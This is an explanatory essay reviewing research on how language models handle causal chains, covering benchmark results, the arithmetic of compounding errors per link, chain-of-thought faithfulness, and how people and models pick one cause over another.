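In a third version of CausalProbe, each question had between one and four right answers. All four models did badly when they had to name every right answer and no wrong ones. When an incomplete answer counted as correct, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 75% and Claude 3 Opus about 85%. These two models rarely accepted a false cause but often left out a true one. Models also under-selected on AER, and finding the same error in older models, on questions that a different team wrote, makes it less likely to be a quirk of AER.

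### Models released in 2026

No one appears to have published a repeat of the backwards-story experiment on a 2026 model. The closest study, *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues, 2026), tests time order. The researchers wrote 360 stories, many with flashbacks, and asked models including GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash how every pair of events in a story related in time. Each prompt also listed the events, usually in the order they appeared in the story.

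DeepSeek and GPT-6-Luna did well when only one of the story and the list put the later event first. In each of those cases, DeepSeek was right on 92% of the pairs it answered, about the same as when neither did. When both put the later event first, as in a typical flashback, DeepSeek's accuracy fell to 74% and GPT-6-Luna's to 71%. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite scored 38% at best whenever the list was out of order. When the story told events in reverse, about three quarters of the three models' wrong answers followed the order of the story.

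Models from 2026 still make mistakes on flashbacks, though the stronger ones make far fewer than GPT-4's near-random answers would suggest. The results aren't directly comparable, because one task asks about time and the other about causes. The tested models were also all cheap ones (the entire experiment cost less than $9), so the best current models may do better.

Models also still rely on parametric knowledge. *Large Language Models for Causal Relations Extraction in Social Media* (2026) gave models hundreds of posts from two hurricanes, Irma and Harvey, after removing every post with useful information about the disaster, and asked for a causal graph. GPT-5.5 still produced plausible graphs, which scored 0.58 for Irma and 0.41 for Harvey on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the reference. It must have drawn on what it already knew about hurricanes. Grok 4.3 refused to draw a graph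 for Harvey, which was the better response given the lack of information.

*METER* (2026), a benchmark of causal questions about a given text, discards any question that models can answer without the text. On the remaining questions, irrelevant passages distracted the models, and on harder questions their answers often departed from the text. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) found a similar weakness on 40 real policy cases whose outcomes researchers had measured. Models went wrong when the evidence contradicted intuition. The paper suggests that written reasoning may be weakest at its first step, where an intuitive guess sets the direction for the rest.

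*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) appeared in February 2026 but tested only Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, so it is a poor source for how 2026 models behave. Its design is still clever, with pairs of similar questions about the same events that have opposite answers. One asks whether umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon (no), and its partner asks whether the monsoon causes both (yes). Wang, Zhu and Li trained the model on one question from each pair and tested it on the other, so a model that matched wording to answers would get the test question wrong.

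Before training, the model scored between 53% and 63% on the three types of causal structure, where guessing would score 50%. Training on answers alone hardly changed this. Training on both answers and written reasoning raised accuracy to 89% for forks and 86% for colliders, but only to 69% for chains. The model had learned to reason about the structure of the events, but its accuracy dropped by an average of 16 points when Wang and colleagues put irrelevant sentences in front of the reasoning.

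## Errors that grow with the length of the chain

Chains were the hardest causal structure for the small model that Wang, Zhu and Li trained. A chain can also be any length, and each added link is another place where a model can make an error. Researchers often call the result "degraded multi-hop reasoning", a phrase that covers two different failures.

A model can misjudge whether the first event in a chain led to the last. In the wildfire example, it might deny that the skipped maintenance led to the evacuation. Or it can connect the two events correctly but leave out the steps between them, for instance by writing that the company neglected its power line and so the town had to leave, without mentioning a spark or a fire.

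A test for one kind of failure can miss another. When familiar stories ran backwards, GPT-4o did well on direct questions but could barely put the events in causal order. On AER, models often named one correct cause and stopped, so their answers were incomplete but contained no false conclusion.

*CCRV-Bench* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images. It counts an answer as complete only if it identifies the right things in the image, the right mechanism and the right conclusion. Across 14 models, 68.3% of answers were complete on ordinary questions and 50.4% on questions with explicit constraints. If the three parts were equally hard and independent, a model that got each part right about 80% of the time would give complete answers only about half the time.

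### How small errors add up

Suppose a model judges each link of a chain correctly with probability p, and its errors on different links are independent. The probability that it judges all n links correctly is then pⁿ.

| Accuracy per link | 5 links | 10 links | 20 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

A model that gets each link right 95% of the time will get all of a ten-link chain right only about 60% of the time. To get the whole chain right 95% of the time, it would need 99.5% accuracy on each link.

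The model's conclusion about how the first event affects the last can be right more often than that, because mistakes sometimes cancel. Suppose each event either raises or lowers the next, and the model gets the direction of each link wrong 5% of the time. An even number of errors leaves the overall direction correct, so over ten links the conclusion is right with probability (1 + 0.9¹⁰)/2, or about 67%.

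Mistakes are rarely independent, because a model that misunderstands a document will probably get several links wrong. Suppose a model is 99% accurate per link on 90% of documents and 59% accurate on the rest, for an average of 95%. If its mistakes were independent, it would get every link in a ten-link chain right about 60% of the time. It actually does so 81% of the time, because its mistakes are concentrated in fewer chains.

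Errors caused by an earlier error don't lower the chance of getting every link right. A model that gets link three wrong may reason from that mistake and get links four to ten wrong as well. This makes the answer much worse, but the chain already contained an error. The chance of getting every link right falls faster than the table predicts only if later links are harder even when the model has made no mistakes so far.

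Checking also changes the sum. If a second look corrects a share c of the wrong judgments but overturns a share f of the right ones, the accuracy per link becomes:

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

If a model judges each link correctly 95% of the time, a check that corrects 60% of its mistakes without overturning any right judgments raises accuracy per link to 98%, and a ten-link chain is then right 82% of the time. If the check also overturns 5% of the right judgments, the figure for the chain drops to 50%, which is worse than not checking. The check helps only if it overturns less than about 3% of them. In Chang's experiment, GPT-5.2 abandoned 12.7% of its correct judgments when challenged. At that rate, even a check that caught every mistake would leave only 28% of ten-link chains wholly right. An ordinary self-check puts less pressure on the model, so it should overturn fewer right judgments, but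 the model may also miss a mistake for the same reason it made it.

### Two steps in one go

A model that answers immediately has to connect the steps without writing them down. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues named this difficulty the compositionality gap, which they measured as how often a model gets a two-step question wrong when it answers each step correctly on its own. A model may know that Stevie Wonder sang "Superstition" and who his mother was, but fail when asked for the mother of the singer of "Superstition". The gap was about 40% for the GPT-3 models of the time, and it did not shrink as the models grew.

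In 2024 Sohee Yang and colleagues tested whether Llama 2 internally identifies a song's singer when asked to name the singer's mother. They found good evidence that it often did, but weaker evidence that it then used the singer to find the mother. Larger versions of the model were better at the first step but not at the second.

One explanation is that a model produces each word by passing information through a fixed series of layers, so if it works out "Stevie Wonder" in a late layer, few layers remain for looking up his mother. Writing the name down solves this because the name becomes part of the text, and the model can then use all its layers to answer the question about his mother as a separate step.

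That works only if the model uses what it has written. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measured how much each written step influenced the final answer. The influence had nearly vanished by the fifth step of six on school maths problems, and at the ninth to eleventh step of twelve on a bracket-matching test. In one model, Google's Gemma, the late steps of a logic task interfered with an answer the model had already worked out correctly. Some late steps may only restate a finished answer, in which case their lack of influence does no harm. But this lack of influence means that a complete-looking chain is imperfect evidence of how the model reached its conclusion.

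### Length on its own

Language models can follow long chains when the links are simple. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested sixteen open models on chains of rules about random symbols (if A then B, if B then C) with between 1 and 128 steps. Most were at or near 100% up to 64 steps. At 128, every model trained only to follow instructions still scored 100%, and the weakest model, a small one trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, scored 70%. If errors occur at a fixed rate, even that 70% score implies 99.7% reliability per step. A model that was 95% reliable per step would get through 128 steps about once in 700 attempts.

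The models that lost accuracy were all reasoning models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b made no errors on the trials it finished, but it ran out of space on two others, which the researchers left out of its score.

Algebra gave nearly the opposite result. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested seven models on problems with up to twelve steps, each depending on the one before. Most models were perfect up to four steps, and all of them scored zero by step eleven or twelve. GPT-4o mini fell from 100% at four steps to 0% at five. The paper attributes the collapse to compounding errors, and gives the example of a 5% error rate per step, which it says would push the chance of a wrong answer past 50% by step twelve. That chance would actually be 46%, so the models should still have solved more than half of the twelve-step problems. Something other than a steady error rate caused the collapse, perhaps the length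 of the working or more awkward numbers. The scores also move in jumps of 25 and 50 points, which suggests that there were only a handful of problems at each length.

Most causal generalisations have exceptions, and *DERELAB* (2026) reflects this better than either of the previous tests. It tests conclusions that new information can overturn, as when someone infers that an animal flies because it is a bird and then learns that it is a penguin. Five of nine models assigned a lower probability to the right answer when the new information was more steps away from the conclusion, with drops of up to 6 or 7 percentage points per step. GPT-5.1 showed no such decline, and on hard problems its probability estimates were more accurate for long chains than for short ones. The smallest Gemma 4 model showed no decline either, but only because its estimates were poor at every length.

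### Short and long causal chains

*MDC-Bench* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about causal chains. The researchers built 8,422 multiple-choice questions from research papers in seven fields, using DeepSeek to extract causal chains and write the options. They compared accuracy on chains of up to four events or links (the paper does not define its unit) with accuracy on longer chains. They tested seventeen model setups, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The table gives the accuracy of Claude with extended thinking, the best setup overall.

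| Task | Short chains | Long chains | Setups that did worse on long chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which event does this cause lead to, or the reverse? | 82.06% | 78.47% | 17 of 17 |
| What action would prevent the outcome? | 90.45% | 87.01% | 17 of 17 |
| What happens after an intervention? | 84.11% | 85.90% | 6 of 17 |
| What if the first event had not happened? | 78.27% | 77.89% | 8 of 17 |

The models scored 2 to 7 points lower on long chains in the first task and 1 to 6 points lower in the second. The other two tasks showed no consistent effect. For a single model, a gap of 3 or 4 points on the first task is hardly larger than chance would produce with about 1,900 questions. All 17 setups scored lower, which makes chance less likely, but they all answered the same questions, so the long-chain questions may have been harder for some other reason.

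The drop is much smaller than compounding would predict, and the multiple-choice format may explain why. One question asks which option has the strongest causal relationship with bringing AI into library cataloguing. The right answer is "more efficient and sophisticated information management". The wrong ones include the end of the librarian's traditional role and the worldwide elimination of unequal access to information. A model can pick the most modest claim without following any link in the chain. The models never have to write out the chain, so the test also doesn't measure whether they would leave out steps.

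*Bias Cascade* (2026) tested models on simulating social-science experiments, a task that is not multiple choice. It sorted the experiments into four levels by the number of stages between the treatment and the outcome. With more stages, the simulated effects were weaker and less likely to match the direction of the reference result. Length mattered more for models that had judged the relevant knowledge correctly. This resembles the compositionality gap, since the models knew the fact but could not reproduce it step by step. Another possible explanation is that models without the knowledge did badly at every length and had little accuracy to lose. Experiments with more stages probably also differ from simpler ones in other ways.

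### Comparing a chain with its parts

When a chain has numbers attached, researchers can check whether a model's view of the whole agrees with its view of the parts. Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, did this with the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS). It is the probability that Y would happen if X did and would not happen if X didn't. When X never prevents Y, and nothing hidden influences both, it equals a simple difference:

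PNS = P(Y | do(X)) − P(Y | do(not X))

Here "do" means making X happen or preventing it. The researchers proved that the PNS of a chain is the product of the PNS values of its links.

In the wildfire example, a neglected line sparks in 5% of summers and a maintained one never does, so the PNS of the first link is 0.05. A spark starts a fire in the 90% of summers that are dry, so the PNS of the second link is 0.9. A fire always makes the town evacuate, so the PNS of the third is 1. The product is 0.045. Calculating from end to end gives the same answer, because the town evacuates in 4.5% of summers with a neglected line and in none with a maintained one.

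A model can reach the total for a three-link chain in four ways, depending on which of the two middle events it stops at, and all four should agree. Maasch and colleagues compare a model's estimates with the true values and with one another. The second comparison is useful because it doesn't require knowing the true values. A model that put the first link at 0.1 and the whole chain at 0.09 would be consistent but wrong, while one that put the links at their true values and the whole chain at 0.2 would contradict itself.

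Maasch and colleagues tried the method on a maths word problem with seven models from the Llama, Phi and GPT families, with and without step-by-step prompting. Errors increased with the complexity of the causal paths for every model except o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. A single word problem is a narrow basis for a general claim about reasoning models, though the result fits GPT-5.1's steadiness on *DERELAB*.

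### Nine models explain climate claims

Unlike these tests, *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues, 2025) has models supply the missing steps themselves. Nine models were given 276 cause-effect pairs from arguments about climate change on Reddit and X, such as CO2 emissions → ocean acidification, and had to write every causal chain that could connect each pair. The models included GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and none was newer than early 2025.

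The researchers report 16,230 chains, but their table adds up to 17,095. The difference equals the number of chains that o1 wrote for the Reddit pairs (865). The chains averaged about five links, but the models differed widely. On the pairs from X, o1 averaged 4.3 links per chain and Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, averaged 11, partly because of one chain of 523 links. When a model wrote more chains for a pair, they tended to be shorter.

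This variety makes omission hard to measure. Anyone can split a link into smaller steps, so a four-link chain leaves nothing out compared with a seven-link chain unless someone has decided in advance which steps count. The researchers therefore tested whether the links were sound by splitting up the chains and asking each model yes-or-no questions about its own links.

The models mostly said yes when researchers asked whether each event caused the next, but they also said yes to about half of the links when the researchers reversed them. Some of those answers are defensible because climate processes feed back on themselves. For example, melting ice exposes darker surfaces, which absorb more heat and melt more ice. Still, accepting about half of the reversed links suggests that the models have a weak grasp of causal direction.

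The researchers then changed the wording from active to passive, from "Does X cause Y?" to the equivalent "Is Y caused by X?". On two measures of disagreement, where 0 means that every answer stayed the same, the models scored between 0.09 and 0.24 for links in the original direction and between 0.25 and 0.51 for reversed links. Allein and colleagues see this as evidence of the position heuristic. It may be, but the measures show only that answers changed, not whether they changed in favour of the event mentioned first. The researchers also ran each question only once, so they could not tell how often a model would change its answer to the identical question. The models said yes to about half of the reversed links, and random answers at that rate would also differ about half the time.

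The researchers found no consistent fall in quality as chains got longer. Longer chains had a larger share of sound links in some models and a smaller share in others. This is consistent with the arithmetic of compounding errors, which assumes a fixed error rate per link. At the same error rate per link, a ten-link chain is more likely than a five-link chain to contain a bad link.

Human judgments were also unreliable. Ten master's and PhD students in communication judged 36 of o1's chains, with four students rating each chain. A majority accepted the links in 27 chains and found 24 chains coherent. The students' verdicts on the links matched the models' on only half of the chains, but the students barely agreed with one another. Fleiss' kappa was 0.084 for the links and 0.035 for coherence. The abstract's statement that human evaluation "confirmed" the chains' coherence is too strong for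 agreement so close to chance.

In one case the models were probably right and the people wrong. All four students accepted a chain that began with climate change causing ocean acidification and ended with species at risk of extinction, while nearly all the models rejected it. The sea becomes more acidic because it absorbs carbon dioxide, which also warms the planet. Climate change and acidification are mostly two effects of that one cause, though they can look like cause and effect.

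### When causation does not pass along a chain

Even when every step in a causal chain is correct, the first event may not be a cause of the last. In a well-known philosophical example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive. But the boulder did not cause the hiker to survive, since the hiker would have been safe without it.

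The wildfire example has the same structure when the chain is extended. The spark caused the fire, the fire caused the evacuation, and the evacuation saved the residents, but people would not credit the spark with saving them.

In both stories the early event affects the outcome by two routes. The boulder threatens the hiker's life and also triggers the movement that protects it, and the two effects cancel. A causal graph needs an arrow for each:

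```
boulder → hiker ducks → hiker survives
   └──────── threatens ───────↑
```

The multiplication rule therefore fails here. Once the boulder is rolling, survival depends entirely on ducking, so both links in the top row have a strength of 1 and their product is 1. But the boulder's true effect on survival is 0. The theorem from Maasch and colleagues applies only where every route from cause to effect passes through the same middle event, and the lower arrow bypasses it.

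Philosophers disagree about whether the boulder is a cause of the survival. David Lewis defined causation so that it always passes along a chain, which makes the boulder a cause. Under the but-for test, it is not. A model that answers "no" when asked whether the first event caused the last is therefore applying a respectable standard, the one that most causal benchmarks use for individual links.

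Chains can also fail without a second route. Allein and colleagues give an example of a threshold effect: cold → narrowed blood vessels → higher blood pressure → stroke → death. Each link can be true, but a chilly morning raises blood pressure much less than it would take to cause a stroke. Chains can also fail through scene drift, in which the middle event changes meaning between links, as "rejection" did in the earlier bankruptcy story.

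Alternatively, the effect may weaken along the chain. If each of five links has a probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) of 0.5, the PNS between the first and last events is about 0.03, and "no" is a reasonable short answer to whether the first causes the last.

Benchmarks seldom allow for the possibility that the first event in a chain does not cause the last. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* counts every event in a chain as a cause of all the later ones, so a model that answers "no" about the first and last events is marked wrong even when it has good reason. Wang and colleagues use the first event of a chain as the question and the last as the right answer, and acknowledge that threshold effects may weaken the connection between them. One of their examples of an intervention runs from a high-salt diet to medication for high blood pressure to a lower risk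 of heart disease. The chain describes the medication's effect correctly, but scoring its first and last events as cause and effect would reward models for saying that a high-salt diet lowers the risk of heart disease.

These mistakes in the answer key become more likely as chains get longer, because each link can introduce a second route, a threshold or a change of meaning. Suppose the key gives the wrong answer for an extra 2% of chains with every link added. A model that reasoned perfectly would lose 2 points per link, and its scores would look just like those of a model whose reasoning degrades with length.

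## Why one cause is picked over another

People rarely recite a whole causal chain, even when every link is sound. Asked why the town evacuated, most would mention only the fire, or perhaps the spark. Karafyllis and colleagues treat a preference for near or dramatic causes as a bias in language models. To judge that claim, it helps to know how people choose causes and whether models choose the same way.

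### Abnormal events and deliberate acts

The legal philosophers Hart and Honoré held that people pick whatever was abnormal as the cause, but they also gave special weight to free and deliberate human acts. If an arsonist drops a match in dry grass, we trace the fire back to the arsonist and don't go on to blame the shop that sold the matches.

In *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, Hilton and Slugoski (1986) proposed a psychological model based on abnormality. In this model, a cause must be necessary for the effect and, much as in Cheng and Novick's account, must also distinguish this case from the cases the questioner has in mind. The later experiments in *Attribution in conversational context* favoured abnormality over an older theory that people look for whatever regularly accompanies the effect.

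Those experiments also dealt with how people adapt an explanation to what the listener already knows. A neighbour who has lived through the drought wants to hear about the spark, while an engineer who has seen the spark wants to hear about the maintenance. Often the questioner doesn't state the comparison. Hilton (1991) uses the example of why the United States dropped the atom bomb on Japan. If the questioner is comparing Japan in 1945 with North Korea in 1951, a good answer is that the United States had no reason to fear nuclear retaliation from Japan's allies. That answer wouldn't help someone who wondered why the United States used the bomb at all.

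People also seem to favour causes that the listener cannot see. In an experiment with 284 participants, *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation* (2025) found that people inferred the state of hidden causes from the evidence and then cited those causes more often than existing theories predict, perhaps to spare the listener the same inference.

Leaving causes out is normal in conversation and often helpful, but it becomes an error when the question asks for all the causes, as AER's does.

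### Why normality matters

An event can be abnormal because it is unusual, like a sunny winter in Oregon, or because it breaks a rule. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, describe how both affect people's judgments about causes. In one story, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them and professors may not, though both do. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later there is none left for an important message. People tend to say that the professor caused the problem. They are much less likely to say this when the story allows professors to take pens. In another version, professors always take pens and assistants never do. People still blame the professor, so the rule affected their judgments more than the habit did.

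The normality of one cause also affects how people judge another. Alex wins a game if a coin lands heads and two dice total more than 2. He throws heads and a 12, and wins. If the rules instead require the dice to total more than 11, which is unlikely, the same throws win, but people are less inclined to say that he won because of the coin. This doesn't happen when either the coin or the dice alone would be enough to win.

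Icard and colleagues explain these effects by supposing that people imagine how things might have gone, and that they imagine normal events more readily than abnormal ones. For a cause C, their measure comes to:

strength = P(C absent) × N + P(C present) × S

N is 1 if the effect would not have happened without C, with everything else unchanged, and 0 otherwise. S is the probability that C would bring about the effect when the other causes vary as they normally do. When C is abnormal, people mostly imagine it not happening, so N counts for more than S.

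For the coin, with an easy dice roll, the strength is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 35/36, or about 0.99. With the hard roll, it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/36, or about 0.51. If either the coin or the dice alone is enough to win the game, N is 0 and S is 1, so the coin's strength is 0.5 however hard the dice roll is. The measure also led to a new prediction, that abnormal events should sometimes seem less causal, and two experiments confirmed it.

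The wildfire gives a similar result. Nine summers in ten are dry, and one in a hundred has a spark. The spark's strength for the fire is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.999, and the dry summer's is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.11. Both are necessary and one link from the fire, so nearness does not explain the difference.

Abnormality does not explain every choice. Suppose Mike knocks over a bottle, Jack reaches out to catch it, and Peter gets in the way. Both Mike and Peter were necessary for the spill, but most people say Mike was more of a cause, as *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* describes. Making something happen seems to count for more than removing an obstacle to it. People also tend to blame actions more than omissions. The skipped maintenance in the wildfire probably broke a rule, which would make people more likely to pick it as the cause, but it was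 also an omission, which would make them less likely to.

### Credit along a sequence

In a sequence of events, people might choose the last one, the first one or something in between. Spellman (1997), in *Crediting Causality*, proposed that they credit each event by how much it changed the probability of the outcome, given what had already happened. Here is that calculation for the wildfire, using the made-up numbers from earlier:

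| Event, in order | Chance of evacuation afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the story starts | 0.9% | |
| The company skips maintenance | 4.5% | +3.6 points |
| The summer turns out dry | 5% | +0.5 points |
| The line sparks | 100% | +95 points |
| The grass burns | 100% | 0 |

The spark gets nearly all the credit. Although the fire is the nearest cause, it gets none because it was certain to follow once the line had sparked.

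Spellman's rule can favour either the first or the last event in a sequence. Suppose two friends win a prize if their coins match. The first toss leaves their chance at one half and the second decides the outcome, so the second friend gets the credit or the blame. In a row of dominoes, the first push makes the rest nearly certain to fall, so the push gets the credit. Four experiments with college students found both patterns. They also found that the order in which people learned about the events affected their judgments, as it does with language models.

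Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *When contributions make a difference*, tested the idea with 41 people, who assigned credit and blame on a scale from 0 to 10 to members of three-person teams in an invented sport. The athletes performed one after another, and a team needed 15 points to qualify. When all three scored the same but the first two had already settled the result, the third athlete received about 2 points less blame than the others for a loss and nearly 3 points less credit for a win. But even after the result was settled, people's judgments of the third athlete still depended on how well the athlete performed. Spellman's rule doesn't predict that, since nothing the athlete did could change the outcome.

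Gerstenberg and Lagnado list other problems with the rule. If somebody poisons a man and he then dies in a car crash, people say the crash killed him, although the poison had already made his death certain. People also prefer to pick a deliberate act as the cause over a physical event that changes the probability of the outcome by the same amount.

Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010), in *Selecting explanations from causal chains*, compared the two kinds of cause directly. In chains of purely physical events, people tended to choose the more recent cause. When the earlier cause was a human action, they traced the effect back through the recent cause to that action, which is very close to what Hart and Honoré said of the law. In a second experiment, people's choices were more closely related to how sufficient they judged a cause to be than to how much they judged it to vary with the effect.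 Judgments of sufficiency accounted for only part of the preference for human actions.

None of this settles the AER questions about Kabul and Brexit, where both the nearer and the more distant causes were human decisions.

### The best case for near causes

Preferring the nearest cause is still a reasonable default, because influence usually fades along a chain. Take a chain A → B → C → Y in which each effect is linear, so that raising one variable by a unit raises the next by 0.8 units. The effect of each variable on Y is the product of the links between them:

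- C: 0.8
- B: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64
- A: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

Suppose A causes B, B causes C, and C causes Y, and the strengths of the links multiply. If each link has a strength of 0.8, about half of A's influence reaches Y. If each has a strength of 0.5, an eighth does. Someone who knows only that each link is weaker than 1, and who has to name one cause, should name C. Each extra link is also another claim that might be false, so "C caused Y" is a safer statement than "A caused Y".

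The arithmetic stops working in several situations, and some of them are common.

**Necessary conditions.** Necessity doesn't weaken along a causal chain the way strength does. If C can't happen without B, and B can't happen without A, then C can't happen without A, however long the chain is. In the wildfire example, all four events are equally necessary. A linear model also assumes that effects add up, but a spark and a dry summer combine more like multiplication, because there is no fire if either is missing. We therefore can't say how much the spark contributes on its own.

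After an accident, people usually ask why it happened because they want to prevent the next one, and the nearest cause is often the one they can do least about. The electricity company can't guarantee that a line will never spark, but it can maintain the line, which in the example cuts the yearly risk of evacuation from 4.5% to zero. The useful cause for the company is therefore the distal one, the lack of maintenance, while for the fire brigade it is the fire.

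A cause's contribution depends on how much it changes as well as on its strength, so a weaker cause further back can contribute more than a stronger, nearer one. If A rises by 3 units and C also rises by 1 unit for unrelated reasons, A adds about 1.5 units to Y, while C's own rise adds 0.8.

If A also affects Y directly, with a strength of 0.3, its total effect is 0.51 + 0.3 = 0.81, slightly more than C's.

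A good explainer would therefore start from the nearest cause and move back to an earlier one when any of these situations applies. The models' errors on AER could come from failing to move back, but a model that never did so would still be right quite often.

### The earlier cause in a story

The most direct comparison of how models and people treat an earlier cause comes from research on grammar. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) used 16 short stories that linguists had written for experiments on people. In one, Rob and Alisha are doing housework. Rob deals with the dishes, then Alisha waters the plants and starts arranging flowers in a special vase. After a few sentences about her terrible day, there is a loud noise. The researchers asked seven models why there was a noise.

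Either person could have made the noise. The versions differed only in the verb, "Rob was washing the dishes" or "Rob washed the dishes". The unfinished action is a more likely cause, since Rob could have dropped a plate. People pick Rob's action more often when it is unfinished, and so did the models. On average, the models named it 35% of the time when it was unfinished and 17% when it was finished.

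But the models named the earlier action less often than people did. Even in the finished version, about a third of people blamed the dishes, and all seven models did so much less often. Most models also blamed the dishes less often than people did in the unfinished version, though the larger models came closer. The models were GPT-4o and six open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families, all from 2024. Each item was run with 30 variations of the prompt, so a single odd phrasing can't explain the result.

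This looks like a preference for near causes. It is better evidence than the AER tally because the two candidate causes have similar roles and the experiment has a human baseline, but there are three reasons for caution.

The scoring may have lowered the figure for finished actions. A language model marked the open-ended answers and was instructed to reject any that indicated the action had been completed. It could have rejected "The clean dishes fell off the rack", even though that answer identifies Rob's dishes as the source of the noise. The model agreed closely with one of the researchers on 128 answers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93), but that doesn't rule out the problem if the researcher applied the same rule.

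The models may also have misread unfinished actions as finished. Shown "Lena was running down the stairs", they agreed only 18% of the time that Lena was not yet downstairs, compared with 71% for people. This misreading would have given them less reason to connect the action to the noise.

Finally, the earlier action may simply have been less prominent by the end of the story. When given a few letters to complete into a word right after the sentence about Rob, the models often produced a word from that sentence. At the end of the story, they did so about a third less often. A model could therefore fail to mention Rob because his action had become less prominent, without comparing the causes. The models' answers can't be marked wrong, since the story never reveals what made the noise.

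### Whether a middle link seems stronger

Another reason to choose a near cause may be that causes in the middle of a chain seem stronger than they are. In the experiment mentioned earlier from *Chain Versus Common Cause* (Keshmirian, Willig and colleagues, 2024), people rated the same link in a chain, in a fork and on its own. For instance, some read that high interest rates lead to loan defaults, which lead to inflation, while others read only that defaults lead to inflation. Both groups rated how likely it was that defaults lead to inflation. How the defaults came about should not affect that likelihood.

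On a 100-point scale, the 323 participants rated the link about 9 points higher in a chain than in a fork, and about 7 points higher than when it stood alone. They rated the link similarly in a fork and alone. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that people see the middle event as the mechanism that makes the chain work.

The evidence for both gaps is weaker than the main result suggests. Both passed the usual test of significance, but their Bayes factors were 0.86 and 0.71. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit a real difference and no difference, and these values slightly favour no difference.

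The researchers gave the same questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Luminous Supreme Control, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha, and concluded that the models had a similar bias. The averages suggest something else:

| Structure | Models' average rating |
|---|---|
| Chain | 67.6 |
| Fork | 64.9 |
| Link on its own | 55.1 |

The models rated the chain only about 3 points above the fork, and both about 10 points or more above the lone link. In people's ratings, the chain stood out from the other two. Mentioning any third event seems to have raised the models' ratings, whether or not it formed a chain.

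The models matched people most closely at high temperatures, between 1.0 and 1.9, where the models' answers are very random. The comparison measures how far apart two sets of ratings are but not which set is higher, and randomness alone creates some distance. The experiment also included no questions about the first cause in a chain. It therefore gives little reason to think that models overrate near causes.

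### Normality in models

Language models respond to normality too, though not always as people do. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collected 144 stories from earlier psychology experiments and asked 25 people a yes-or-no question about each. In one story, a merry-go-round horse can carry only one child. Suzy is on it, Billy climbs on against the rules, and the horse breaks. People tend to say that Billy caused it, although it took both children's weight to break the horse.

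The researchers labelled each story by six factors: whether all the causes were needed or any one was enough, whether the person knew what would happen, what type of norm was involved, whether the event was normal, whether it was an action or an omission, and whether it came early or late. They then compared the average answer with and without each factor. People were about 25 percentage points more likely to say an event caused the outcome when the event was abnormal.

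OpenAI's 2022 model text-davinci-003 preferred abnormal causes even more strongly than people did. Small models such as Alpaca-7B had no such preference, perhaps because they could not work out which event had broken the norm. People, GPT-4 and the first version of Claude gave more weight to broken rules than to unusual events, while text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT did the opposite.

The models' overall agreement with people was low, with GPT-4 highest at 43%. The possible answers were yes, no and "ambiguous", and people were split on 46 of the 144 stories.

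*Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on 1,093 such stories. In one story, Janet's job is to oil the machines, and she forgets. Kate, who works in human resources and isn't responsible for the machines, notices but doesn't oil them either, and a machine breaks down. According to the answer key, Kate was a cause of the breakdown, because she knew Janet had forgotten and let the machine break down.

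Seven ordinary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched the answer key on 59% to 65% of the stories. Asking them to think step by step raised or lowered their scores by less than 3 points. Two reasoning models did worse: DeepSeek-R1 scored 57% and QwQ-32B scored 55%. A model that always answered yes would have scored 54%.

These scores are not as bad as they look. Four people who tried 100 of the stories averaged 66%. The answer key records what most people said in the original experiments, so a 51–49 split in favor of "yes" counts as "yes", and anyone who gives the minority answer is marked wrong.

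Zhang and colleagues then had the models follow the theory step by step. A model first identified the events and judged whether each was necessary, sufficient, deliberate or a breach of a norm. A fixed rule then turned those judgments into an answer. For example, when causes were jointly needed, an event counted as a cause if it was deliberate or broke a norm. This raised every model's score, to 72% for GPT-4 and 70% for DeepSeek-R1.

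Part of that gain is circular, because GPT-4o wrote 930 of the stories by rewriting older ones, and the researchers checked the answers to those stories with the same rule. All the answers agreed with the rule, which gave an advantage to a method that applied it. But the method also helped on 187 older stories with answers from human experiments, where GPT-4o's score rose from 62% to 74%. The models could often assess the individual factors in a human judgment correctly but did not combine them as people do.

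### Two causes of one effect

If models learned to choose causes from human writing, they might also have learned human mistakes. The best test uses questions about two independent causes of one effect, which 48 students had already answered. In one story, high urbanisation and low interest in religion can each raise social mobility. People tend to explain away too little and to treat the two causes as linked, so learning that one is present makes the other seem more likely even when they know nothing about the effect.

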